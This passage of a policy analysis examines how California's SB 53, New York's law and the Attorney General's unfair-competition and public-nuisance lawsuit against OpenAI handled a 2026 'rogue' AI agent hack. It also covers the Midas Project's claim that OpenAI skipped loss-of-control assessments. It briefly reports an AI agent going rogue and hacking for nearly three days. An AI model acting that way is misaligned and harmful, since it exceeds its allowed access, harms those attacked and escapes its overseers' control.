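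The bill was also weak here because its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". Bonta would have had to argue that OpenAI's testing was not reasonable, or rely on the separate duty to take reasonable care against dangerous models. The Board of Frontier Models would have had no role in responding, though from 2027 it could have approved stricter guidance on testing.

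Under SB 53, Cal OES should have had some warning. If OpenAI kept to the usual three-month schedule, the office would have received about two internal-use summaries by early July. But the law only requires a summary of "any assessment" the company makes, so the summaries would not cover a risk the company never assessed. DIGIT would have been in a similar position if New York's law had been in force.

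### How California responded

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Cal OES does not seem to have announced any action. It may have acted privately, since the law keeps incident reports confidential, and its first annual report need not mention an event that was not a critical safety incident. Pho adds that Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

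In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents like the hack to become more frequent and more serious. Their November guide to the law similarly lists getting enough information about them to the government among the things California still has to do.

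California Attorney General Bonta did not need SB 53 to act. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that at least one other authority had already subpoenaed the company.

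According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. The lawsuit should help him get more information, because both sides in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

The suit relies on two old legal theories. One is unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the claim that the company made deceptive statements about safety. The other is public nuisance, conduct that harms or threatens a whole community. A court can order whoever is responsible for a nuisance to end it.

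Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, calls the money damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties, which punish a company rather than compensate its victims.

These older laws may cost OpenAI more than SB 53. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading statement separately. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson by this method over its marketing of pelvic implants. Reaching that sum under SB 53 would take 302 violations at the maximum penalty of $1 million each.

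SB 53 could still matter to the case because the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published safety framework, the company may have violated SB 53 even though it had no duty to report the attack. The unfair competition law lets the state seek an injunction against a practice that another statute makes unlawful, which would partly make up for SB 53 not providing for injunctions.

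OpenAI disputes the suit. Barmann reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, promised to keep working with Bonta's office and told reporters that the suit singled the company out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". Other developers' incidents may well show that the challenge is common, but that is a weak defense to a claim that OpenAI's own testing was unsafe.

The response was also slow. The attack lasted less than three days, and the lawsuit came about four months later. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so if the state asks for one, but the state first has to know that an attack is under way.

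### Complaints under SB 53

No lawsuit seeking penalties specifically for a violation of SB 53 appears to have been announced by early December 2026, and there is no public record of a report through the Cal OES channel. Because the reports are confidential, the lack of a public record is weak evidence about how much developers use the channel.

The most detailed public accusation comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group accused OpenAI of at least three violations. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It had also promised to place the model in one of three risk tiers for each.

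OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no tiers for any of them. It did publish tests under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy does not assess loss of control, a danger that the July attack had just brought to wide attention.

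OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work and the newer document as an explanation of how that work fits legal requirements.

The accusation looks fairly strong on loss of control. A large developer must follow its framework and publish summaries of the assessments it makes under it. If OpenAI assessed the models for loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it did not assess them, it seems to have broken its promise. OpenAI has a better answer on hacking and weapons, because it could argue that its other tests covered the same risks under different labels.

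The penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million. A ruling on how literally a company must follow its own framework may matter more than the amount, since a strict ruling could encourage companies to promise less. Bonta's office has said it is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law but does not seem to have said whether it is pursuing this complaint.

The case also shows that outsiders can act without access to confidential reports. The Midas Project only had to compare two sets of published documents, and no California agency has a duty to make that comparison.

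### Sharing reports between states

From January 2027, a developer that operates in both states will have to report the same critical safety incident to each. Sharing these reports would help the two offices notice if a company gave them different accounts, and would give California early access to what New York learns within 72 hours.

Narayan proposes sharing the reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. DFS staff already know how to handle another state's confidential material, because state bank regulators share licensing records and examination files through systems run by their national association. Narayan argues that New York could use the platform without a new law. That seems right for sending reports, because DIGIT may give both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to cover other states.

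California would find it harder to share information with New York in return. Its law lets Cal OES send incident reports to the federal government and to "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own. The law does not mention other states, and its sharing clause omits the summaries. Cal OES would also need someone to give it access to the platform, because it is not a financial regulator.

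Reports could also become less confidential when one state shares them with another. Reports that DIGIT shares are exempt from New York's public records law, but New York can't exempt them from California's. California's exemption covers incident reports that developers submit to Cal OES, but not copies that DIGIT sends. Cal OES might be able to rely on a general exception for information it receives in confidence, but DIGIT would want to settle that before sending a summary of an unreleased model's dangers. A shared platform would also let hackers find several states' reports in one place.

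Illinois's SB 315, one of the laws that Ziosi and colleagues trace to California's example, will add another set of rules when it takes effect at the start of 2027. It is unclear which Illinois agency will receive incident reports. That choice will affect how easily the state can join a sharing arrangement, because an emergency agency, like Cal OES, would need new access to a financial regulators' platform.
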